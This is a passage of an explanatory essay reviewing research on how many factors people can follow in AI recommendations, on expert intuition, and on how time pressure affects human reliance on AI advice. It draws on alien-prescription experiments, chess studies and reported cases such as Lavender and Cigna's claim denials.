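The limit of 32 does not contradict a limit of four, because participants could judge each concept separately. They could decide whether the photograph showed a lamp without thinking about the bed. They never had to remember the concepts or relate them to one another, and the software did the adding. If the doctor's screen asked her to confirm each reading in turn, she could probably get through far more than four, but she might still not know which of them the recommendation depended on.

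### When people want or benefit from more

People do not always prefer the shortest explanation or understand it best. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* compared people's preferences for explanations with three features and with six, which fall on either side of the supposed limit of four. Some explained why a person had seen an online advertisement, for example by listing websites the person had visited, and others explained a loan decision. People tolerated moderate complexity, which the researchers say contradicts common wisdom. The experiment did not measure how well people understood the explanations.

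Lage and colleagues also cite earlier studies of how well people understand models. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) varied how complete and accurate the explanations of a recommender system were, and found that more complete explanations helped participants understand how it worked. Other researchers found that people sometimes understand larger models better than smaller ones.

Extra information may also be easier to use if people receive it in stages. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, tested machine-learning experts on a model that predicts acute kidney injury. The experts began with a patient's data, the model's prediction and one explanation, then received explanations of other aspects of the model. Their performance and confidence improved.

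An operator might not benefit in the same way, because the participants knew how to read such explanations and were analysing a model rather than responding to an alarm. They also had longer to think about the case as they received more information, which could explain part of the improvement. But the result is evidence against the view that each additional piece of information reduces people's understanding.

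### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

Some recent experiments use the same kinds of test but vary the type or quality of an explanation instead of its size. For example, *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses simulation and counterfactual tests to compare explanations that give rules with those that give weights. Such work can help interpret the older results because it shows what else makes a model hard to predict.

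In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants tried to predict a simulated AI that sorted series of data by the peaks and troughs in one small region. Each participant received explanations at one level of correctness. Predictions were worse when the explanations were moderately incorrect, and further errors in the explanations changed little. But even with fully correct explanations, only some participants learned to predict the AI well. People can evidently fail to predict a model even when its rule is simple and the relevant information is all in one place. A low score on a model with eight factors therefore can't show that eight were too many unless researchers also know how the same people do with two.

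*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared types of explanation for loan decisions. People given counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the decision to be different, said they understood the explanation less well than people who saw how the factors had contributed. This fits with Lage's finding that counterfactual questions were the hardest for participants, though the loan result is based on people's ratings of their own understanding.

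A language model can explain a recommendation in a sentence or a page, and a page may cover ten factors or only two. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* gave people more to read by adding a language model's text to charts, but the gains it reported were in self-rated understanding and trust. To learn whether longer written explanations overload operators, researchers would have to vary the number of words and the number of factors separately, then test whether people can say what would change the recommendation.

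Some writers still rely on general limits of memory. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue that a person who reads a table with 500 columns one variable at a time quickly exceeds a working-memory limit of seven plus or minus two items. They use this to support explanations that group related features. However, they report no experiment, and someone who reads variables one after another does not have to remember them all.

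### Does performance break at four?

None of these experiments shows a sudden drop in performance after four factors, and most of them could not have shown one. The apartment experiments tested only two factors and eight. In the first experiment, errors were $132,000 with two factors and $261,000 with eight. Those results fit a steady rise of about $21,500 per added factor, but they would be the same if errors had stayed at $132,000 up to four factors and jumped to $261,000 at five. Ramaswamy's smallest explanations had eight concepts, twice the four-factor limit.

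The alien experiments are a better test because they include five concepts. People did not make many more mistakes with five concepts than with three. If they could no longer follow an explanation once it had a fifth concept, they should have, even without a time limit. This is evidence against the strong version of the four-factor claim for recommendations that people can work through in steps, with the rules in front of them and as much time as they need.

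It is weaker evidence for the gradual decline that the weak version predicts. Accuracy did not decline. Answers took longer on average with each added concept, but the researchers summarised the times with a straight line, which can hide a jump. For example, if the second, third and fourth concepts each added two seconds and the fifth added 20, the line would rise by 5.6 seconds per concept, which is within the range that the earlier paper reported. Each participant also answered only two questions at each number of concepts, too few to find the point at which that person begins to struggle.

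The main evidence for a sharp drop is still the 2005 experiment with graphs about cake, in which participants had to consider the factors together. People who add up apartment prices or look for lamps can deal with each factor separately, and people who follow rules about aliens can settle one concept before moving to the next. The difference between the results may therefore depend less on the number of factors than on whether people can consider them one at a time.

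Researchers could test this by giving people models with three, four, five and six factors, each in an additive version and a version in which all the factors interact. The two versions would need to be about the same length, as in the 2005 experiment. If people are limited by how many variables they can relate, they should do much worse on the interacting version once it exceeds that limit, while the additive version should mainly take longer. If they are limited by the amount of material, both versions should become harder at about the same rate.

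The existing experiments support giving doctors more time with a complicated recommendation better than they support limiting recommendations to four factors. A hospital could not simply allow six seconds per concept, though, because that figure comes from people who were reading unfamiliar rules about aliens.

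## How do experienced people decide when many factors bear on a case?

The people who worked out what to prescribe for aliens had no experience with such cases. The emergency doctor has seen hundreds of feverish, confused patients, and she was treating them long before her hospital had a recommendation system. If experienced people decide well without relating all the factors at once, an operator may not need to relate them all either. And if experienced people can't say what drives their own decisions, a hospital that expects them to say what drives a machine's decisions is expecting more of them than it does now.

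### Which factors does an expert use?

Psychologists usually infer the answer from an expert's decisions. Suppose researchers give the doctor 200 patient records with the same eight readings in each, and she rates from 0 to 100 how urgently each patient needs intensive care. They then fit a regression to her ratings, which is an equation of this form:

rating = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>8</sub>*x*<sub>8</sub>

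Each *x* is a reading, and each *b* after the first is its weight. Software picks the weights that bring the equation's results as close as possible to her ratings. If the weight for lactate is 6, her rating rises by six points on average for each extra unit of lactate in patients who are otherwise alike. If the weight for white-cell count is close to zero, she probably makes little use of it.

This method can miss factors. Fever and a fast pulse often occur together, so the software may not be able to determine which of them she responded to. An equation that only adds up factors also hides interactions, such as the one between pulse and beta blockers. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) used a statistical technique that can detect such interactions. Two stockbrokers rated the growth potential of stocks using 11 factors, and both relied substantially on combinations of them.

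Experts base their decisions on a few major variables but believe they use more, according to *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter on intelligence analysis from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. In one experiment it describes, stock market analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities from figures such as dividend yield. They then explained how much weight they had given each figure, in enough detail for someone else to apply the same rules. At least eight studies in various fields have compared experts' accounts with equations fitted to their decisions, and the equations always described the decisions better. The comparison favours the equations if researchers make it using the same decisions the equations were fitted to.

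The chapter quotes an explanation from 1964, which it calls speculative. It suggests that people remember considering each factor at some point, but don't notice that they seldom consider more than one or two together. If that is right, experts usually consider well under four factors at a time, even when they have looked at all of them.

But these studies can't show that experts are unable to use more factors. In a very sick patient, temperature, pulse and breathing rate tend to rise together, so a doctor who knows two of them may learn little from the third. The relevance of information matters as much as the amount, and Shanteau's *How much information does an expert use? Is it relevant?* (1992) addresses both. A doctor who relies on three relevant readings can do better than a student who relies on eight and gives most weight to the wrong ones.

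Equations fitted to experts' judgements can even be more accurate than the experts. Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists with opposite views of experts, describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in their 2009 article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using 861 patients' scores on 11 personality-test scales. He then fitted an additive equation to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, even though they left out any interactions the clinicians saw between the scales. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to inconsistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days, while an equation always gives the same result.

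### Betting on horses with 5 to 40 items of information

Paul Slovic also tested whether experts decide better when they have more factors. Eight experienced handicappers, people who predict the results of horse races, looked at a list of 88 variables, such as the jockey's record and the number of days since a horse's last race. Each chose the 5 variables he would most want to know, then the top 10, 20 and 40. For each of 40 past races, with the names removed, he ranked the top five horses using his 5 variables, then again with 10, 20 and 40, and stated his confidence each time.

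*Additional information*, an online chapter on decision-making, gives the average results for picking the winner, except those for 20 items. The entries for 20 items come from written descriptions of the results.

| Items of information | Winners picked | Handicappers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 20 | about the same | higher than with 10 |
| 40 | 17% | over 30% |

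Each race had ten horses, so someone guessing at random would pick the winner 10 per cent of the time. The handicappers did better than that, and with five items of information they judged their own accuracy well. When they were given another 35 items, they became much more confident but no more accurate.

Extra information also made the handicappers less consistent. They often changed their rankings when they judged a race a second time, and changed them more when they had more information. Slovic reports this in a passage that the blogger Big Al transcribes in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020).

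The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Slovic described the study while it was still in progress, in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (1973), a talk at a finance meeting in Napa, California. The University of Oregon's archive lists the talk as a presentation, Decision Research's *Reports & Presentations* lists it as a conference paper, and the CIA chapter cites it as an unpublished manuscript, so the study seems never to have been peer reviewed.

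The study was also small, with eight handicappers and 40 races. A handicapper who picks 17 per cent of the winners has picked about seven, so one or two lucky races can change that figure noticeably. With more information, three of the eight became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance alone might produce.

Accuracy may have stayed flat because each handicapper had picked his most useful items first, leaving little for the later ones to add. That is a simpler explanation than a limit on how many factors people can combine, though the result fits both. Nobody received fewer than five items, so the study can't show whether two or four would have been enough.

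The rise in confidence has better support. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which extra information increased confidence more than accuracy. In one, college football experts predicted the results of games (The Health Care Blog, *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people fail to allow for the cognitive limits that stop them using additional information well.

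An older experiment by Stuart Oskamp found the same pattern in 32 psychologists, who read a case file in four parts and answered 25 questions about the person after each part. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that after the first part they answered 26 per cent of the questions correctly and were 33 per cent confident. By the end, more than 90 per cent were overconfident, although their accuracy had not improved significantly.

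More information can even reduce accuracy. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), basketball fans who bet real money earned less when they knew the teams' names, but still believed the names helped them. A hospital that adds readings to a doctor's screen may therefore make her more confident in her answer without improving it.

### Recognising a position or a fire

Regression shows which factors influence an expert but not how she takes them in. The best-known evidence on how experts take in information comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested three players, ranging from a master to a novice. In one task the players copied a position that stayed in view, and in another they rebuilt a position from memory after looking at it for five seconds. Chase and Simon used the players' glances and pauses to identify chunks, the groups of pieces that a player took in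 together. They counted pieces put down in quick succession as one chunk and treated a gap of more than about two seconds as the start of another.

Chase and Simon built on work by Adriaan de Groot, who had found that chess masters could rebuild a position from a real game after seeing it for five seconds, while novices could not. Masters did far worse when the pieces were placed at random. According to *Chase and Simon*, a set of notes on their paper, this implies that a master has an ordinary memory span but remembers the pieces in larger chunks. Kahneman and Klein cite Chase and Simon's estimate that masters can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, a skill that takes about a decade of serious play to develop.

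Later studies refined this account. The title of Gobet and Simon's 1996 article, *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, contradicts the common claim that masters have no advantage with random boards. *Expert Chess Memory* repeated the 1973 experiment and found that masters used substantially larger chunks than the master in the original study. In *Chunks in expert memory*, players usually recalled no more than three chunks.

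In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five boards for five seconds each, and the experts remembered more pieces than the original theory allowed. They favour the explanation that experts also have templates, which are large familiar structures in long-term memory with gaps that experts can fill quickly. The doctor may have a similar structure for sepsis, with one gap for the likely source of the infection and another for drugs that could hide a symptom.

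The chess evidence therefore supports a small limit on chunks, perhaps as low as three, but counts against applying that limit to factors. A player can remember two dozen pieces as three chunks if he or she has seen such groups before. This evidence is about memory, and remembering a position is easier than knowing what to do in it, but masters seem to be better at both. De Groot concluded that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

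Gary Klein and his colleagues studied people who have to act on what they recognise. Commanders at a fire have too little time and information to list their options and compare them. The researchers expected them to compare just two. Instead, as Kahneman and Klein recount, the commanders usually thought of only one and went through these steps:

1. They recognised the situation as one of a familiar kind, which brought a plausible action to mind.
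2. They imagined carrying out that action in the fire in front of them.
3. If it seemed likely to work, they did it. If it had a flaw, they adjusted it.
4. If they could not easily adjust it, they went on to the next most plausible action.

Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making. Researchers have since found it among military commanders, system designers and managers of offshore oil installations. A fire commander recognizes the kind of fire from the smoke, the building and the spread of the flames together, instead of weighing each factor separately and adding up a score.

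Experts may also handle many factors by fitting them into a story. In a chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993), Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie propose that people sometimes build a plausible explanation of the information they have and choose the decision that fits it. A doctor who thinks "he had a chest infection, it has spread, and the drug is hiding his pulse" has linked several factors as causes and effects. She can also say what would change if one link were wrong, which a doctor who only recognises a pattern may not be able to do.

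Experts can recognise a situation correctly even when they can't explain how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied neonatal intensive care nurses who noticed life-threatening infections developing in babies before blood tests confirmed them. The nurses could not at first describe how they knew, but by asking them about particular babies, the researchers identified a range of signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of those in adults. Researchers in a later study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and based a training programme on them.

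### When intuition deserves trust

A chess master's intuition about a position and a pundit's about an election can feel equally certain. Klein had seen fire commanders use intuition successfully, but Kahneman's own had failed when he was a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

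The two agree that intuition is trustworthy only when the environment is regular enough for the signs available to an expert to predict what will happen, and the expert has had a chance to learn those regularities. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus that people develop expertise in decisions only under particular conditions. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, adds that researchers had disagreed about how skilled experts are partly because they had studied different fields. Those who studied clinical psychologists found little skill, while those who studied physicists found a lot.

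According to the CIA chapter, experts learn from practice only if they get systematic feedback and can connect a right or wrong judgement with the combination of factors that led to it. Chess players get this feedback within a game. The emergency doctor gets less of it, because her patients leave for other wards and she may never hear whether the man had sepsis.

A recommendation system could further weaken the feedback a doctor gets from her patients. If she accepts the system's advice and a patient recovers in intensive care, she can't tell whether he would have recovered without it. After years of working with the system, she may therefore have learned less about sepsis from her patients than a doctor who trained before it arrived.

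### Learned patterns and a machine's reasons

The chess results support the idea that an experienced doctor can group several readings into one chunk. Grouping would let her deal with more than four factors, though it would not raise the limit on how many chunks she can hold or how many variables she can relate.

However, the doctor learned her patterns from patients, and the system may combine the factors differently, so recognising sepsis may not tell her why the system recommended intensive care. The mismatch is likely to be greatest when the system has found a combination that doctors don't recognise, which is also when an AI is most useful. She might then have no familiar pattern to draw on, much like a chess master looking at a random board.

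She could perhaps learn the system's patterns too. A model that nobody updates is more regular than any disease, because it always gives the same output for the same readings. She also sees that output immediately, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions she should be able to develop a good intuition for what the system will recommend. Learning to sense when it is wrong would be harder, because she would need to find out what happened to the patients. An update could also make some of what she had learned obsolete.

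Even without knowing the system's reasons, she can imagine carrying out its recommendation, as a fire commander does with the first action that comes to mind. She might then realize that the man is too unstable to move, or that the patient on the other ward needs the bed more. She would not notice a false lactate reading unless something about the man made her doubt it.

A defender of AI systems could object that experts also fail the tests of understanding applied to operators. The stock analysts inaccurately described how much weight they gave each factor, so they might well have been wrong about which change in the figures would have reversed a prediction. The handicappers changed their rankings on a second attempt, so they could not have reliably predicted them. If a hospital trusts experienced nurses who can't explain how they spot an infection, it seems inconsistent to reject an AI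 system because its operators can't explain it.

As the objection says, a hospital can rely on a good record without an explanation, as it does with the lactate analyser. But the hospital asks the operator, unlike the nurses, to approve reasoning that isn't her own and to catch the cases the system gets wrong. If she has neither the system's reasons nor a trustworthy intuition of her own, she has little basis for spotting those cases.

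## What changes when the decision must be made in real time?

If the doctor had an hour to decide, she wouldn't need a trustworthy intuition or an unusual memory, because she could work through the readings on paper. The argument's third premise is that an operator working in real time can't do this. Whether that is true depends on how long she has, how long each step takes, and what she does when she realizes she won't finish in time.

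### What a short deadline takes away

Some of the checks the doctor would lose don't depend on working memory. With more time, she could have the lactate test repeated, look up when the man last took his beta blocker, or ring a colleague who has seen the system go wrong. Each brings in information that isn't on her screen, and she may need it to catch a false reading, which can look just like a true one. A doctor who could hold all eight readings in mind would still lose these checks, and so would a doctor whose system used only two.

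Waiting can also help an operator check an AI's recommendation. In Tim Miller's hypothetical example, the controller could spot the climbing aircraft only because a second alert followed the first. A controller who had to give a final answer to the first alert would have done so without seeing the second.

Time pressure may also reduce working memory itself. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier research in which the stress of time pressure narrowed people's attention, reduced their working memory capacity and led them to use less of the available information. Conklin and colleagues, in their paper on submarine crews, cite work in which moderate stress helped performance and overwhelming stress harmed it. If hurried people have less working memory, the second and third premises are not independent.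 Cowan's estimate of three to five chunks comes from laboratory studies, and an operator in an emergency might manage fewer. That would support the argument's conclusion but not its choice of four.

### A rough estimate of the time needed

In the experiments with alien patients, each new concept added about six seconds, so going from one to five would add about 24 seconds. The rates in the earlier paper by mostly the same researchers give a range of 18 to 34 seconds. These are rough estimates for untrained people on an artificial task with no deadline, and they leave out the time the rest of the question takes.

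Swaroop and colleagues adapted the alien puzzles for their own experiments. Participants with no timer and no AI took 63 seconds per alien on average, more than twice as long as the doctor has.

Dividing the deadline by the estimated time per step gives the number of steps an operator can take, on the generous assumption that the operator does nothing else. At six seconds per step, the doctor can take five steps in her thirty seconds, and air traffic controllers can take 30 to 50 in their three to five minutes. It is a coincidence that five steps is close to a limit of four factors, since the doctor could take ten steps if she had a minute, or 15 in her thirty seconds if practice cut each step to two seconds.

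The kind of step matters too. People took roughly one and a half to two seconds per photograph to say whether it showed a lamp or a bed. If the doctor needed 2.2 seconds to compare each reading with its threshold and add the points, she would finish all eight in about 18 seconds. So the third premise is probably false for her if she already knows that the score is additive apart from one interaction, and true if she has to search all 28 pairs for interactions herself.

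### How long reviewers reportedly take

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, an AI-based system that the Israeli military allegedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham had interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers. A source quoted in Longreads (2024) said that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The Guardian had early access to the testimony, and in its article, carried by Magzter as *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, an officer gives the same figure, mentions handling dozens of targets a day, and claims to have added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval".

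The Israel Defense Forces dispute this account. The IDF told the Guardian that the supposed system was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It didn't say how long an examination takes, so the 20 seconds remain an allegation by unnamed sources. Three officers, out of more than a hundred people interviewed, told the New York Times that some units treated anyone listed on Lavender as a confirmed militant. The IDF (2025) later replied that it knew of no such cases and that they would breach its protocols.

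Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and finds them partly compatible. On its reading, the ethical and legal issue is whether anyone analyses and vets the targets after the machine's initial assessment and before a strike.

If the officers' account is accurate, they checked only the target's sex, and the army did not require them to find out why the system had chosen the person, so their failure did not come from having too many factors to relate. The time needed for each target does not explain the hurry either, since 50 targets at 20 seconds each take less than 17 minutes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that such cursory checks probably result from automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts.

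According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, the sources told the Guardian that before the faster procedure, several members of the military discussed each target and a legal adviser had to sign it off. If so, each analyst lost the chance to ask a colleague, one of the checks the doctor also loses. For a different task, assessing civilian casualties, the IDF agreed in its 2025 statement that its officers could not feasibly use some measures during certain phases of the war, though it denied that this broke the law.

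The second often-cited figure, 1.2 seconds, is much shorter. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had spent that long on average on each of more than 300,000 claims they denied over two months of 2022. An algorithm called PXDX compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which at 1.2 seconds each is about 40 hours of work. The average is therefore unlikely to be the time anyone spent reading a case, and former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

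Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said nobody lost care because the reviews took place after treatment. When members sued over the system, Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", The Hospitalist reports. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but argued that requiring doctors to review each one would cost more and that everyone gains when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care.

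Cigna's doctors were not working in real time, and the system's rule seems to have depended on only two factors, the diagnosis and the procedure. The patient in ProPublica's main example had a vitamin D blood test, and seven months later an independent reviewer found that it was justified. A doctor could understand the rule completely and still not know whether this patient needed the test. People can therefore approve recommendations without understanding the case, even when there are few factors and plenty of time. This makes a short review time poor evidence for a limit of four factors, and better evidence of what an organisation asked its reviewers to do or how many cases it gave them.

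### AI advice with and without a timer

Swaroop and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure in two online experiments by giving people the same task with and without it. Participants followed rules to prescribe medicines for sick aliens, much as in the earlier alien experiments. In one puzzle, the rules said that brain fog counted as low blood pressure, an intermediate symptom, and that an alien with low blood pressure, migraine, thirst and bloating should get tranquillisers.

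Two medicines were acceptable for each alien, but one addressed more of the symptoms. Participants scored 1 for the better medicine, 0.5 for the other acceptable one and 0 for anything else. The AI recommended the better medicine about 60 per cent of the time, the other acceptable one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, so someone who always copied it would average 0.70. The AI gave one intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, as its reason.

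Participants under time pressure saw two clocks, one counting down the whole session and the other counting down 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned orange, then red, then showed negative numbers, but participants could still answer after the 60 seconds ran out.

Some participants had no AI, some saw its recommendation together with the question, and others answered first and could then revise their answer. For the rest, the software chose among these arrangements at random for each alien. The first experiment had 159 participants, about 20 of them in the group without AI. Everyone completed four five-minute blocks, two with the clocks and two without.

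| AI advice | Score: no clock / clock | Seconds per alien: no clock / clock | Followed wrong or second-best advice: no clock / clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 / 0.59 | 63 / 41 | not applicable |
| Shown with the question | 0.74 / 0.72 | 48 / 39 | 51% / 56% |
| Shown after a first answer | 0.75 / 0.75 | 65 / 56 | 37% / 42% |
| Random mixture | 0.70 / 0.65 | 61 / 44 | 59% / 65% |

People without AI took a third less time under pressure and scored about the same. This suggests that they had time to spare, which would count against the third premise, although 20 people are too few to rule out a modest drop in scores. People who saw the advice with the question also got faster. They followed poor advice slightly more often, but the increase was not statistically significant.

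The first experiment's design may have hidden a larger effect, because people who had already worked with the clocks stayed quick when the clocks were removed. That made their blocks without a clock a poor comparison, so in the second experiment Swaroop and colleagues gave each of 316 new participants a single 20-minute session, either with clocks or without.

In this study, people who saw the AI's advice with the question followed wrong or second-best recommendations significantly more often under time pressure than without it. Under time pressure, they also followed such recommendations more often than people who had to answer before seeing the advice, and they worked faster. Without time pressure, the groups with AI did not differ significantly in speed or in how often they followed poor advice. Their accuracy did not differ significantly even under time pressure.

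Participants can be equally accurate without understanding the AI's recommendations equally well. Copying the AI scored 0.70 and working alone scored about 0.58, so a person could improve their score by copying without thinking. In the first experiment, participants who saw the advice with the question scored 0.72 under time pressure, barely above the score for copying. To learn whether time pressure reduced their understanding, researchers would have to ask them what would have changed the recommendation, as in a counterfactual test.

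The measure of poor advice also combines two different mistakes. A participant who checks that tranquillisers fit the alien's symptoms has verified the recommendation, but she has to go through the other rules to find out whether another medicine would fit better. Hurried people might naturally stop after the first check. The doctor could likewise confirm that the man's readings justify intensive care without considering whether the patient on the other ward needs the bed more.

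These participants were members of the public, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. In each round, they had a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall and offset some of the harm that time pressure had done when they worked alone.

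The experts abandoned correct estimates for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7 per cent in the AI round, and the time limit did not increase this rate. But when time was short, their errors in these cases were larger, and they relied on the AI significantly more.

Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's prediction. If the expert's estimate was 30 per cent, the AI's prediction was 50 per cent and the two had equal weight, the model would give a final estimate of 40 per cent. The AI's prediction had more weight with the time limit than without it, but still slightly less than the expert's own estimate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in the first round.

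Relying more on advice when time is short can be sensible. If a deadline makes a pathologist's own estimate worse but not the AI's prediction, she should give the AI more weight. When the AI is wrong, however, the extra weight moves her further from the truth. That could explain why the errors grew without becoming more frequent.

Neither study varied the number of factors behind the AI's advice, and people can't divide the task of estimating tumour cells by eye into a known number of inputs. The studies therefore support the claim that people rely more on AI when hurried, but they don't show that this starts when the advice depends on more than four factors.

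Time pressure does not always affect reliance on automation in the same way. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and others on people who answer first and then see the advice. Their reliance could go up or down, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began. An operator who has to judge first and has little time left when the advice appears may keep her first answer.

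### Reviewers whose capacity changes

Most of these experiments compare a hurried condition with an unhurried one. On a real shift, the pressure changes from hour to hour, and Conklin and colleagues base their proposal for submarine crews on this variation. They argue that current methods select alerts for human review by risk or uncertainty, as if the reviewer's capacity were always the same.

The proposed system would classify load as high if there were more than 15 vessels nearby, three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, or a torpedo in the water. Five to 15 nearby vessels would count as medium load. As load rose, fewer alerts would reach the crew member. The system could handle each alert itself and keep a record, request a check of the riskiest step, request a full review of the reasoning, or send the alert to specialists on shore.

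The proposal treats the crew's workload and the system's exposure to attack as separate quantities. During a routine communications window, the crew may have little to do, but an intruder could use the connection, so the system would show more alerts. During torpedo evasion with no outside connection, the crew is fully occupied and an attack over a network is less likely, so the system would hold back minor alerts. The hardest case combines high workload with high exposure. A submerged boat that must not transmit also can't consult specialists on shore, so its crew may lose that help when they have the least time to think.

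Conklin and colleagues present no data on whether any of this works, and they say their thresholds still need calibration against recorded readings and human performance.

They do cite outside figures suggesting that many reviewers fall behind. A 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI put the average at 4,484 alerts a day for a security team, which could not deal with 67 per cent of them. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is one alert every 19 seconds. Each team has several analysts, so 19 seconds is not the time each person has to review an alert, but the volume helps explain why analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alert.

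If capacity varies in this way, any fixed limit on the number of factors will be too strict at some times and too lenient at others. A doctor might follow a six-factor recommendation on a quiet morning and fail to follow a three-factor one while a second patient is collapsing. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that under the proposed remedy, in which the system handles more by itself under load, the operator may get used to approving whatever is left. They would therefore keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly make people review a sample.

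### Showing a supervisor more of the machine's reasoning

Another response to the third premise is to give the operator more insight into the system while she supervises it. This could save her time if it shows her where to look, but it could also slow her down because she has more to read.

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared two kinds of help for people working with an AI that recommended trajectories. One was context, meaning information about the task and its surroundings that the AI had also used. The other was a one-sentence explanation that named two or three measures as the reason for the recommendation. Each of the 180 participants had context, the explanation, both or neither.

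Context and explanations led to the same level of agreement on final decisions. But people given context were less likely to rely on the AI when they shouldn't, and were better at identifying the conditions in which it made mistakes. Both context and explanations made participants more confident in their decisions. They also raised mental demand by the same amount and had little effect on frustration.

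The explanations named only two or three measures, fewer than the supposed limit of four, and still made the task more demanding. When the AI was wrong, the measures they named contradicted its recommendation or left it unclear whether the recommendation was right, so an attentive reader had some reason to doubt it. People who saw the situation itself seem to have been better able to judge the AI than people who read its reasons. For the doctor, context might mean a display of how the man's readings have changed since he arrived, instead of a sentence attributing the recommendation to lactate and breathing rate.

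Srivastava and Feigh reused results from their earlier experiments for the groups that got only context or no help, so the groups being compared may have differed in ways other than what they saw. The participants were also recruited from an online platform and did not supervise vehicles or plants for a living.

Conklin and colleagues cite a long-running study of a working security centre, where analysts used language models mainly to make sense of a situation and build up context, and made the final decisions themselves. The study's researchers recommended showing analysts evidence rather than recommendations.

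Higher mental demand doesn't always mean slower decisions. In the first alien experiment with clocks, people who weren't under time pressure answered faster when they saw a recommendation and a reason with the question than when they had no AI. But that comparison can't separate the effect of the reason from that of the recommendation. Reading the reason might have taken several seconds, while not having to find a medicine themselves saved people even more time.

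Experienced operators may not read the explanations at all. Simkute's doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024), reviews research in which experts found explanations of AI output frustrating and unhelpful and did not engage with them. She proposes that designers adapt explanations to the user's expertise, the risk and the time pressure. Her framework is based on published research and workshops with interface designers, so it still needs to be tested on experts working to a deadline.

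### Understanding before the alarm

Some decisions happen too fast for anyone to understand them at the time. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes the Phalanx and Goalkeeper, weapon systems from the 1970s that defend ships against incoming threats. Operators set minimum and maximum limits for features such as speed and angle of approach, then switch the system on. It finds, tracks and fires at whatever falls within those limits, while the operators supervise and can physically disable it. They have no time to work out why it selected a particular object, but they can know what it will fire at because they set the limits beforehand.

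The hospital could also do some of the doctor's thinking in advance. In its invented scoring system, no single factor is worth more than two points and the threshold is 8, so a recommendation with a score of 10 or 11 would stand even if any one factor were wrong. The hospital could let doctors accept such recommendations at once. For a score of 8 or 9, it could have them start treatment but ask a second doctor before they give away the bed. The man scores 9, so his doctor would ask a second doctor. His doctor would have to compare one number with a rule, and the people who wrote the rule would have had weeks to consider how the factors interact.

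Preparation of this kind makes the third premise less important. In thirty seconds, the operator only has to judge whether the preparation covered the case in front of her, rather than work out how the system works. Experience can help in a similar way, as when fire commanders recognise a familiar kind of fire.

But a rule made in advance can fail in cases that its designers did not expect. Schraagen notes that the ship systems will also destroy a friendly target that meets the criteria. The hospital's rule protects against one wrong factor, but an epileptic seizure can raise both lactate and breathing rate, which together are worth four points. A patient with a score of 10 might then have only 6 points that reflect an infection. A doctor who hasn't been taught about seizures could follow the rule correctly and still send the wrong patient to intensive care.

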